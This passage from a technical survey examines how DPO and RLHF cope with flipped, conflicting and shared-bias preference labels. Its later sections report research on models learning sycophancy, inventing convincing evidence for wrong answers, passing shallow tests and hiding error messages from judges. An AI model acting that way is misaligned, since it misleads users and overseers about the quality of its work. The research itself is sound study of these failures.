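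FA-DPO's guarantee holds only if its estimate of the flip probability is accurate. The proof that training produces an accurate estimate assumes that the policy already predicts true preferences perfectly. In practice, both the policy and the estimate are imperfect, and each is trained using the other. Xu and colleagues begin with a warm-up period, reasoning that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors.

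### Discarding pairs

Partway through training, ROPO also removes the pairs with the highest loss, usually 20% of the data. The policy then generates new answers to the prompt from each removed pair, and ROPO forms a new pair with one of the original answers as chosen and a new answer as rejected.

Filtering by loss can discard correct labels, because a correctly labeled pair can have a high loss if it is hard. In one test on Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in ROPO's highest-loss fifth had artificially flipped labels, compared with 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO's loss. The experimenters had not flipped the other 40% of the pairs that ROPO would discard, although some of those labels may have been wrong from the start. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which could be dropped from training because of one bad label. They recommend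 removing 20% of pairs, but the right share depends on the noise rate, which developers don't know.

The tests used Mistral-7B, with up to 40% of the labels flipped on top of any errors already in the datasets. GPT-4 compared the chat answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the summaries with the chosen summaries in the dataset. The table gives the win rates.

| Method | Chat, no added flips | Chat, 40% | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% |
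|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| cDPO | 76.3% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | 91.1% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 75.8% |

ROPO lost little from the added flips, but it already led DPO by 16 points on summaries without them. Liang and colleagues take this lead as a sign that the original labels were noisy. Fresh answers from the policy may also explain part of it, since they help DPO even with good labels.

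With 40% of the chat labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering raised it further to 88.1%, and adding new answers lowered it slightly. Most of the protection against flipped labels came from the loss, which discards no data. Without added flips, the new loss alone did slightly worse than DPO.

### Reweighting pairs

Dr. DPO (2024) keeps every pair but gives those with a high loss less influence. Within each batch, a pair's weight is proportional to exp(−loss/β′), where β′ is a second adjustable number. With β′ at 1, a pair with a margin of 2 gets about seven times the weight of one with a margin of −2. This exactly offsets DPO's stronger push on the second pair. The developer must choose β′ but doesn't need to know ε.

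In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) compared it with other corrections on Llama-2-7B. GPT-5.1 judged each method's answers to 800 prompts against those of ordinary DPO. The table gives each method's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | Summaries, 40% | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 40% |
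|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | −22 | −15 | −21 | −9 |
| IPO | −42 | −13 | −34 | −11 |
| rDPO | +33 | +41 | +25 | +22 |
| Dr. DPO | +44 | +37 | +40 | +24 |
| PACMR-DPO | +48 | +50 | +45 | +24 |

Qu and colleagues' own method, PACMR-DPO, learns how much weight to give each pair by checking whether the policy still prefers the same answer after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. With 20% of labels flipped on summaries, it gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped labels 0.33. With 40% flipped on dialogue, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so it could hardly tell them apart. Any method that relies on the policy to detect errors has this problem, because the same errors also make the policy worse at detecting them.

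rDPO does much better here than in Liang and colleagues' tests, where it barely improved on DPO, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the training setup. The poor results for cDPO are more consistent, and they fit the calculation that smoothing shrinks the reward gaps twice.

### Reversing labels

A label that is probably wrong still contains information, because its reverse is probably right. RE-PO (2026) estimates how reliable the labels are as training goes on, and trains on each label both as given and reversed. Suppose it currently estimates that a labeller is right 80% of the time, and the policy gives a label a 12% chance. By Bayes' rule, the label has a 35% probability of being correct, so training counts it 35% as given and 65% reversed. The net push is 0.23, the same as FA-DPO's at a margin of −2, because both methods follow from the same formula for flipped labels. The average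 probability of being correct across labels then becomes the new estimate of reliability.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) allows for ties as well as correct and flipped labels. The method, Posterior Label Correction DPO, trains with the ordinary loss at first, then compares each pair's margin with a running average. A margin well above the average suggests that the label is right, one well below it suggests a flip, and one near it suggests a tie. Based on this evidence, the method mixes three losses, one that widens the margin, one that reverses it, and one that pulls it towards zero. It doesn't need a flip rate, but it does need settings for how quickly it starts relying on the policy.

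To test the method against flipped labels, Cho and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared it with a DPO model trained on the original labels. The table shows win rates on the 80 Vicuna chat questions, as judged by a reward model.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
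| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

PLC-DPO scored highest throughout, but these are single runs on 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of five or six points. That may be why ROPO and PLC-DPO both scored higher with 20% flips than with 10%. PLC-DPO also led by a wide margin with few flips, so not all of its lead comes from resisting noise. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it averaged a 60.5% win rate against DPO. ROPO averaged 46.7%, with only 12.7% in its worst combination.

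Reversing a correct label does more harm than discarding it, and PLC-DPO makes this mistake often. With only 5% of labels artificially flipped, a 7-billion-parameter model still put 26.5% of the total weight on reversal. Some labels were no doubt already wrong, but probably not a quarter of them. In a test with 20% flips, a flipped pair got a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The method still improved the model overall. Removing the option to reverse labels cut its average win rate on four benchmarks from 59.0% to 51.6%, and starting the corrections without a warm-up cut it to 48.9%.

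### Methods that assume no flip model

Distributionally robust methods prepare for the worst case within a limited range of possible label errors. DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, needs an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first answer. During training it moves q against the policy's current view by up to

√(ρ q(1 − q))

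where ρ sets how cautious to be. If q is 0.7, ρ is 0.03 and the policy favours the first answer, the method trains as if q were 0.62. This restrains the policy most on close pairs. With a single yes-or-no label, however, q is 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero and the method is just DPO. It can therefore help only when several people vote, or when an AI judge supplies probabilities.

On UltraFeedback with 30% of the preferences flipped and GPT-4o mini as judge, DPO-PRO won 33% to 35% of comparisons, depending on ρ, while DPO won 36% and Dr. DPO 39%. DPO-PRO did best at a flip rate of 60%, but most labels are wrong at that rate, and the right response would be to reverse them all. In a second task, where a model wrote reward functions for a public health programme, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35% with clean labels to 64% with 30% flipped, while DPO's fell from 55% to 45%. Noise should not improve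 a method by 29 points, so these win rates are probably unreliable.

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) apply a related idea to robots. Their policies are diffusion models, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement. Each preference label rules out the policies that would rank the pair the other way. RoDiF rules out policies cautiously, so that one wrong label is less likely to exclude the best one, and it assumes nothing about how errors arise. Vatsa and colleagues report strong performance on long manipulation tasks with 30% of labels corrupted. However, the method assumes that each step of the preferred run is better than the matching step of the other run. A good run can contain a clumsy step, so this assumption adds more wrong labels.

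### Whether a separate reward model resists flips better

In principle, a separate reward model is no more robust to flipped labels than DPO, because flips shrink its reward gaps exactly as they shrink DPO's. It might still do better in practice if it generalises better from the correct labels, or worse if PPO exploits its errors.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review experiment allows a rough comparison between DPO and PPO with a separate reward model. With 40% of the labels flipped, PPO reached an average true reward of 0.78, below DPO's 0.88. On clean labels, both reached 0.99. The experiment was not designed to compare the two methods, and DPO's score moved between 0.72 and 0.93 during training, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is more robust. Still, the results don't support the idea that a reward model filters out random errors.

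The corrections can also be applied to reward models, since they change only the loss for the labels. Smoothing raised PPO's score to 0.87, and the rDPO correction raised it to 0.94. Smoothing lowered DPO's score in the same experiment, so a correction that fails for a direct method may still be worth trying on a reward model.

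## Labellers who disagree

A flipped label is a mistake that the labeller would correct, but many labels contradict each other because careful people want different things. If 30% of labellers sincerely prefer short answers, their labels are implausible under a policy trained mostly on everyone else's. A method that reverses implausible labels, as FA-DPO and PLC-DPO do, may then reverse labels that correctly record what those people want.

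Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the applicants' labels teaches the chatbot to leave this information out, which pleases the majority slightly but greatly harms poorer students.

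### What a single reward makes of a split

Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone follows their own ranking without error, and all pairs come up equally often. The table compares their choices with those predicted by the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards, which are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Labellers who choose the first | Prediction of the fitted reward |
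|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest reward even though A beats both B and C. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 60% and C 20%. When the loss is at its lowest, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as there are in the data. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the rewards must rank the answers by average win rate. Voting theorists call this ordering the *Borda count*, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitted rewards follow it whatever the hidden context is.

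DPO does the same, because it fits the same likelihood to the same labels. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.1, an unrestricted policy trained with either method answers B 95% of the time and A 5%. Switching to the IPO loss doesn't avoid the problem, because its explicit target is the average win rate.

B is a defensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but its lead depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the labellers had never seen C, A would have won. If both answers in each pair are drawn at random, B leads only when C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using rewards estimated from each group's answers. Changing how often each option was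 compared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions and the top option in 136.

The average win rate also obscures how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users love long summaries (reward 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third have the reverse preference, and a third mildly prefer medium ones (1, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either, so DPO ranks them first. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explains that a fitted reward gives more weight to users who are unsure of their choice than to those who are confident.

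Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted order still matches the order of average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. They also point out that, under the Borda count, labellers can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% in the first example claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then B's win rate would fall to 40%, and A would come first.

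The experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, part of which was labelled for helpfulness and part for harmlessness. It tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Models scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time when trained on the helpfulness labels, 4% when trained on the harmlessness labels, and 25% when trained on both. The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Standard DPO can't do this because a policy's probabilities give each answer only one implicit reward.

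### Preferences that run in a circle

A group's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose 34% of labellers rank three answers A > B > C, 33% rank them B > C > A, and 33% rank them C > A > B. Then 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 66% prefer C to A. No set of rewards for the three answers can match all three majorities.

The fitted rewards here are almost equal, with A ahead by about 0.01. At an ordinary β, the policy barely moves from the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches always answering A, even though two thirds of people prefer C. Moving 2% of people from the first group to the second would switch the answer to B.

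Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward with a *preference model*, which reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. It can represent a circle. Its ideal prediction for a pair also doesn't depend on which other answers the labellers saw. The aim is then to find the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

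maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a game between two policies, and its solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, at which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In the circular example, the solution is to answer A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%, and no policy can beat that mixture more than half the time. In the earlier 60–40 example, the solution is to always answer A, because A beats every other answer. The 40% get their last choice every time, so Nash learning does not protect minorities.

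The practical version adds a KL penalty for both players, with a coefficient τ. The main algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer y to a prompt.
2. An opponent, whose probabilities are a blend of the current policy's and the reference policy's, writes an answer y′.
3. The preference model estimates P, the chance that people prefer y.
4. The policy makes y more likely in proportion to P − ½ − τ log(π/π_ref), or less likely if this is negative.

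The blend is used because a policy that trains only against itself can cycle indefinitely. Many game-solving methods converge only on the average of all past policies, which is impractical for a large language model because every version would have to be stored. For a policy that is a table of probabilities, Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy itself converges, with a KL divergence from the solution of at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps.

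Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. When the policy trained against a blend of itself and the reference policy, with one-eighth weight on the reference, it beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Pure self-play beat the baseline 49% of the time, and training against the reference policy alone did so 15% of the time. They caution that the comparison isn't fair, because the two approaches used different learned models and neither was tuned much.

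### Self-play without the game

Later methods simplify the training. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) drops the separate opponent. The policy produces several attempts, and each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats. On simulated control tasks, this method learned faster than methods with a reward model, and it handled circular preferences. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) has the policy play against its own latest version while a penalty limits each change, and proves that the latest policy converges.

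Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), also from 2024, comes closest to DPO. Its theoretical form fits the policy's implicit reward to each answer's win rate against the current policy. In practice, a stronger model scores several of the policy's answers and one by a teacher model, and DPO trains the policy on pairs whose scores differ enough. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues independently reimplemented the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). Three rounds of training raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.7% to 45.3%, and that of a Mistral 7B model from 6.8% to 18.4%.

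These gains are large, but they are poor evidence about disagreement. GPT-4o was teacher, scorer and judge, and each result comes from a single run. Leaving out the teacher's answers lowered the results by at least 6 points. More fundamentally, the scorer marks each answer separately, so it can't represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which were the reason for using a game. The practical algorithm is therefore better understood as iterative DPO with a good teacher, and Tsai and colleagues accept that it doesn't inherit the theory's guarantees.

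### How far each method can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how well a policy trained on comparisons serves people on average. In their model, each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1. Each person's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model, where the reward gap is the utility gap times κ, and a larger κ means that choices follow utility more strictly. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of the achievable average utility. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so the loss comes entirely from information that comparisons leave out.

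Some loss is unavoidable if each person supplies only one comparison. Suppose κ = 4.6, so that people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the labels don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though A's average utility is 0.19 and every other answer's is 0.08.

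In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

which is 2.34 for κ = 4.6. Nash learning achieves exactly this, however close the policy must stay to the reference policy. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. With no limit on the policy's movement, their distortion is at least about κ when κ is large. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show that the Borda count never does worse than twice the Nash figure, or 4.69 here.

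A limit on the KL divergence removes that ceiling, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with κ. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction like the following. Suppose 95% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, and the other 5% value only B, at 1. C makes up 98% of the answers in the data, but the reference policy almost never gives it, so the trained policy can choose only between A and B. Their rewards come almost entirely from comparisons with C. B wins slightly more of those comparisons because the 5% strongly prefer it to C, so the policy picks B. B's average utility is 0.05, compared with 0.21 for A.

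These are worst cases, and the last one arises only when the data differ sharply from the reference policy's outputs. Nobody has yet found an upper bound for RLHF and DPO when the data match those outputs. The bounds depend on people being less consistent when they like two responses almost equally, because that inconsistency is the only evidence of how strongly they feel. As κ grows, the labels show only the order of people's preferences, and even Nash learning's guarantee becomes too weak to be useful.

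### What a direct method needs to know about its labellers

Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across types of user as the goal. They prove that anonymous labels are not enough for any method to learn even how this average ranks answers. For example, if 70% of labels favour answer A, everyone may lean towards A, or 70% of people may always choose it and 30% never do.

Two labels from the same person help to distinguish these explanations. Two independent choices by one person agree 58% of the time under the first explanation and always agree under the second. Shirali and colleagues use such labels to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people, then add an approximate correction for that variance to DPO's prediction. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured the answers that the middle type liked best, although answers that suited the other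 two types had a higher average reward. The corrected version moved towards the answers with the higher average.

An exact method needs a label from every type of user on every pair, and trains only on the pairs where all N types agree:

loss = −log σ(N · margin)

Each type's reward gap between two answers is the log-odds of its choice. Multiplying the odds for all N types adds up their gaps, so among unanimous pairs the log-odds are N times the average gap. Using only unanimous pairs wastes data, because with ten types that each choose the first answer 70% of the time, only 3% of pairs are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every direct loss of this general form that finds the right policy must ignore the pairs on which people disagree.

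The experimenters tested the new loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of labeller, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The implicit reward it produced agreed with the true average on 71.7% of test pairs, against 67.4% for ordinary DPO. With an explicit reward model, the new loss raised agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%. The experimenters redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the results don't show how much data the method would discard. Even without counting discarded data, switching to an explicit reward model helped about five times as much as the new loss.

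Shirali and colleagues suggest a practical method that reintroduces reward models. The developer trains one for each type of labeller, averages their scores, relabels the data and runs DPO on the result. This uses all the data, but the developer must train and store several models and know which type each labeller belongs to.

### Repeated questions and separate policies

Asking each person more questions is another way to measure strength of feeling. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility to be detected. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas a simple averaging method needs four times as many. But the proof treats the repeats as independent, and someone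 asked to compare the same two answers again will probably remember their choice. Current datasets also have far too few votes per person for this method. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, fewer than three each on average.

A developer can also stop trying to suit everybody with the same answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes a growing number of proposals to model several perspectives side by side. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy whose answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. The groups may overlap, and each person supplies one comparison. The method matches Nash learning's distortion bound within every group at once. Its distortion is close to 1, the best possible value, in any group whose members share a favourite that the policy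 is free to choose.

They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate each person's choice. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with the group-based policy and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so optimising for the population as a whole left some groups worse off than no training would have.

Choosing among four coffees is very different from judging a chatbot's open-ended answers, and the method requires knowing each user's groups during both training and use. For a group that makes up 1% of users, reaching a given accuracy takes about 100 times as many labellers as it does for the whole population, unless the developer deliberately recruits from that group. Someone also has to decide which groups count. Shirali and colleagues argue that one policy for everyone may be better than separate answers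 on questions where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

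## Labellers who make the same mistake

Labels that conflict at least show that something needs explaining. When labellers share a bias, their labels agree with one another and nothing in the data looks wrong. If everyone likes long answers more than they should, people choose as though each answer's reward were

true quality + bias

and every method that fits their choices learns the sum, whether it has one stage or two.

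Suppose an answer's true reward is 0.5 lower than its rival's, but labellers add 1 because it is longer. It then appears better by 0.5, so they prefer it 62% of the time, whereas unbiased labellers would prefer it 38% of the time. More labels make the wrong result more certain, as the worse answer wins the majority about 80% of the time with 11 labels and over 99% of the time with 101. With β at 0.1, the best policy for these biased rewards multiplies the odds of the worse answer over the better one by about 150.

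Corrections for random flips can't restore the order of the answers. If 62% of labels favour the worse answer, a method that assumes a 20% flip rate will infer that the true figure is 70%, and widen the worse answer's lead from 0.5 to 0.87. Similarly, labels corrupted on purpose do more harm than random errors because they can all push in the same direction.

### Why labels alone can't reveal the bias

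*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this limit. It describes a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes any errors the person makes. Someone who always picks the longer of two answers may value length, may value accuracy and wrongly take length as a sign of it, or may want short answers and always choose the opposite of what they want. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so even a complete record of a person's behaviour isn't enough to determine what they want.

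Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Reversing the sign of both barely lengthens the program, so the explanation that a person wants the opposite and gets everything backwards is about as simple as the sensible one. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as that whatever people do is exactly what they want. A realistic explanation has to describe human biases in detail, which probably makes it longer, though this last step is argued rather than proved.

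The result allows any planner, so it is more pessimistic than practice requires. The Bradley–Terry model avoids it by assuming that errors are random and that, for any pair of answers, labellers choose the better one more often than the worse one. These assumptions exclude both labellers who get everything backwards and biases that labellers share. If labellers do share a bias, training treats it as part of the reward.

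Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show in *BA-DPO* that when each labeller has a personal bias towards some attribute, such as length, we can learn from their preference labels how the biases differ, but not their average. Suppose three labellers add 0, 1 and 2 points to any long answer. They would make the same choices if their biases were −1, 0 and 1 and long answers really were better by 1 point. Someone therefore has to decide how much the attribute is worth, because the labels don't determine it.

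Separating the two explanations takes evidence from outside the labels, however many labels there are. Suppose experts with plenty of time find 100 pairs in which the two answers are equally good but one is much longer. If ordinary labellers pick the longer answer in 73 of them, their bias towards length is about 1. These pairs are enough to separate the explanations, provided that the experts don't share the bias and that it is about the same size in other pairs.

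An assumption about how people's errors change can also help. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches someone learn a task. If the learner's average loss per step shrinks to zero, the observer can do nearly as well by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. But this doesn't show how much better that action is than the alternatives. To recover the full reward, up to a constant, the observer needs the stronger assumption that the learner's choices follow a known random rule and their estimates of the reward converge on the truth. Neither result helps with labellers who never find out that they were wrong.

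### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is one bias that labellers may share. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right on 71% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. People also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

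Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user with answers that corrected them. The reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it favored the agreeing answer 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the one that another reward model had scored as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

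But agreeing with the user is a mistake only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to judge the user's claim and how much each answer agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic's dialogue data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
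|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where agreement may be right. But Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was wrong. Community Alignment, whose labellers come from five countries, shows almost no overall preference for agreement. So the bias seems to depend on who the labellers are and what the developer asks them to do.

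Training can greatly amplify a small bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that under the best policy for a learned reward, the odds of agreeing with a false belief are

odds under the reference policy × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and answers that agree all get a reward 0.2 higher than corrections. With β at 0.1, the best policy agrees 65% of the time. DPO has the same best policy, so this calculation applies to it too.

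Corrections can earn a higher average reward than agreement and the policy can still become sycophantic. Suppose every correction earns 0.1, while 5% of agreeing answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average reward for agreeing is 0.05. With β at 1, the policy's agreement rate falls from 20% to 19.7%. With β at 0.1, it rises to 99%, because the policy puts nearly all its probability on the few highest-scoring answers.

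Shapira and colleagues tested how often real rewards favour agreement. They took many questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling then made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, which is consistent with the formula.

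AI judges can add their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using scoring instructions that emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 3 percentage points relative to playing them down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions. Sycophancy also has causes other than labels. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training.

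### Convincing wrong answers

Judges in a hurry also share the weakness of approving answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how PPO training exploits this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and computer science students had ten minutes to test it.

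The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they imitated hurried testers by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval rose.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
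|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model trained with the task-specific reward, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. The model had learned to invent more believable evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Its incorrect programs became harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

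Wen and colleagues used old, small models and did not test DPO. Offline DPO might find fewer new ways to mislead judges, since it doesn't search for high-scoring answers during training, but it would still learn from any persuasive wrong answers that labellers had preferred. Online DPO would search in much the same way as PPO.

### Judges who see only part of the work

More time doesn't help if the judge can't see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that does some of its work out of the judge's sight. The judge guesses what happened from what is visible and prefers the run with the higher expected reward under that guess. Training therefore makes the agent's work look good to the judge, whether or not it is good.

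One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user has more trouble fixing it. Installing openly is then worth 1 on average, and hiding any errors is worth 0.5. But when the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, which would be worth 0. The judge therefore values an empty log at −0.5 on average, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.75. Training would favour openness only if the judge were more than 80% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

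The policy looks better because the judge overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. In the opposite fault, *overjustification*, the policy gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. For example, an agent might show that an installation worked by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. Suppose that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. Lang and colleagues prove that if the judge ranks a policy first but it isn't truly best, it must have at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that the judge would not rank first. The result also covers Inverse Preference Learning and DPO, since both fit the same mistaken judgements.

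A trainer who knows exactly what the judge believes can do better. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the judge's beliefs found it in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The labels then show only the average reward of the two cases, and no method can separate the two rewards without further information. Real judges' beliefs are also much harder to describe than a simulated judge's, just as it is hard to know whether people judge clips by reward or by regret.

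### Whether a separate reward model helps

A separate reward model does not automatically protect against labellers' mistakes, because it fits the same labels. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on data in which agreeing with the user was correlated with being correct. When that correlation was weakened in the test data, the model's worst accuracy was 47%, compared with 49% for random scores. Direct training is no safer. Olmo 3, for example, became more sycophantic after DPO.

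Developers can examine a separate reward model before they train a policy with it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. After fitting it to an AI model's preferences, the researchers found a positive weight on sycophancy, although the written principles guiding those preferences discouraged it. They could then refit the model with the rule that no undesirable behaviour may have a positive weight. Most reward models are large networks without such readable weights, but developers can still test them on chosen pairs, combine several, or replace one and train the policy again. With DPO, any bias is in the same parameters that generate the answers, so it is harder to remove.

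A bias that developers already know about is easier to handle. Ferrara and colleagues' method, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), gives labeller k an adjustable bias b_k:

loss = −log σ( margin + b_k · (a(chosen) − a(rejected)) )

Here a(y) is 1 if answer y has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The policy learns less from a choice that the labeller's bias can explain. The partition function still cancels because the extra term doesn't involve it, so the method needs no reward model. In practice, if training starts from the reference policy with the biases at zero, the attribute stays about as common as it was before. Developers can also choose a different rate.

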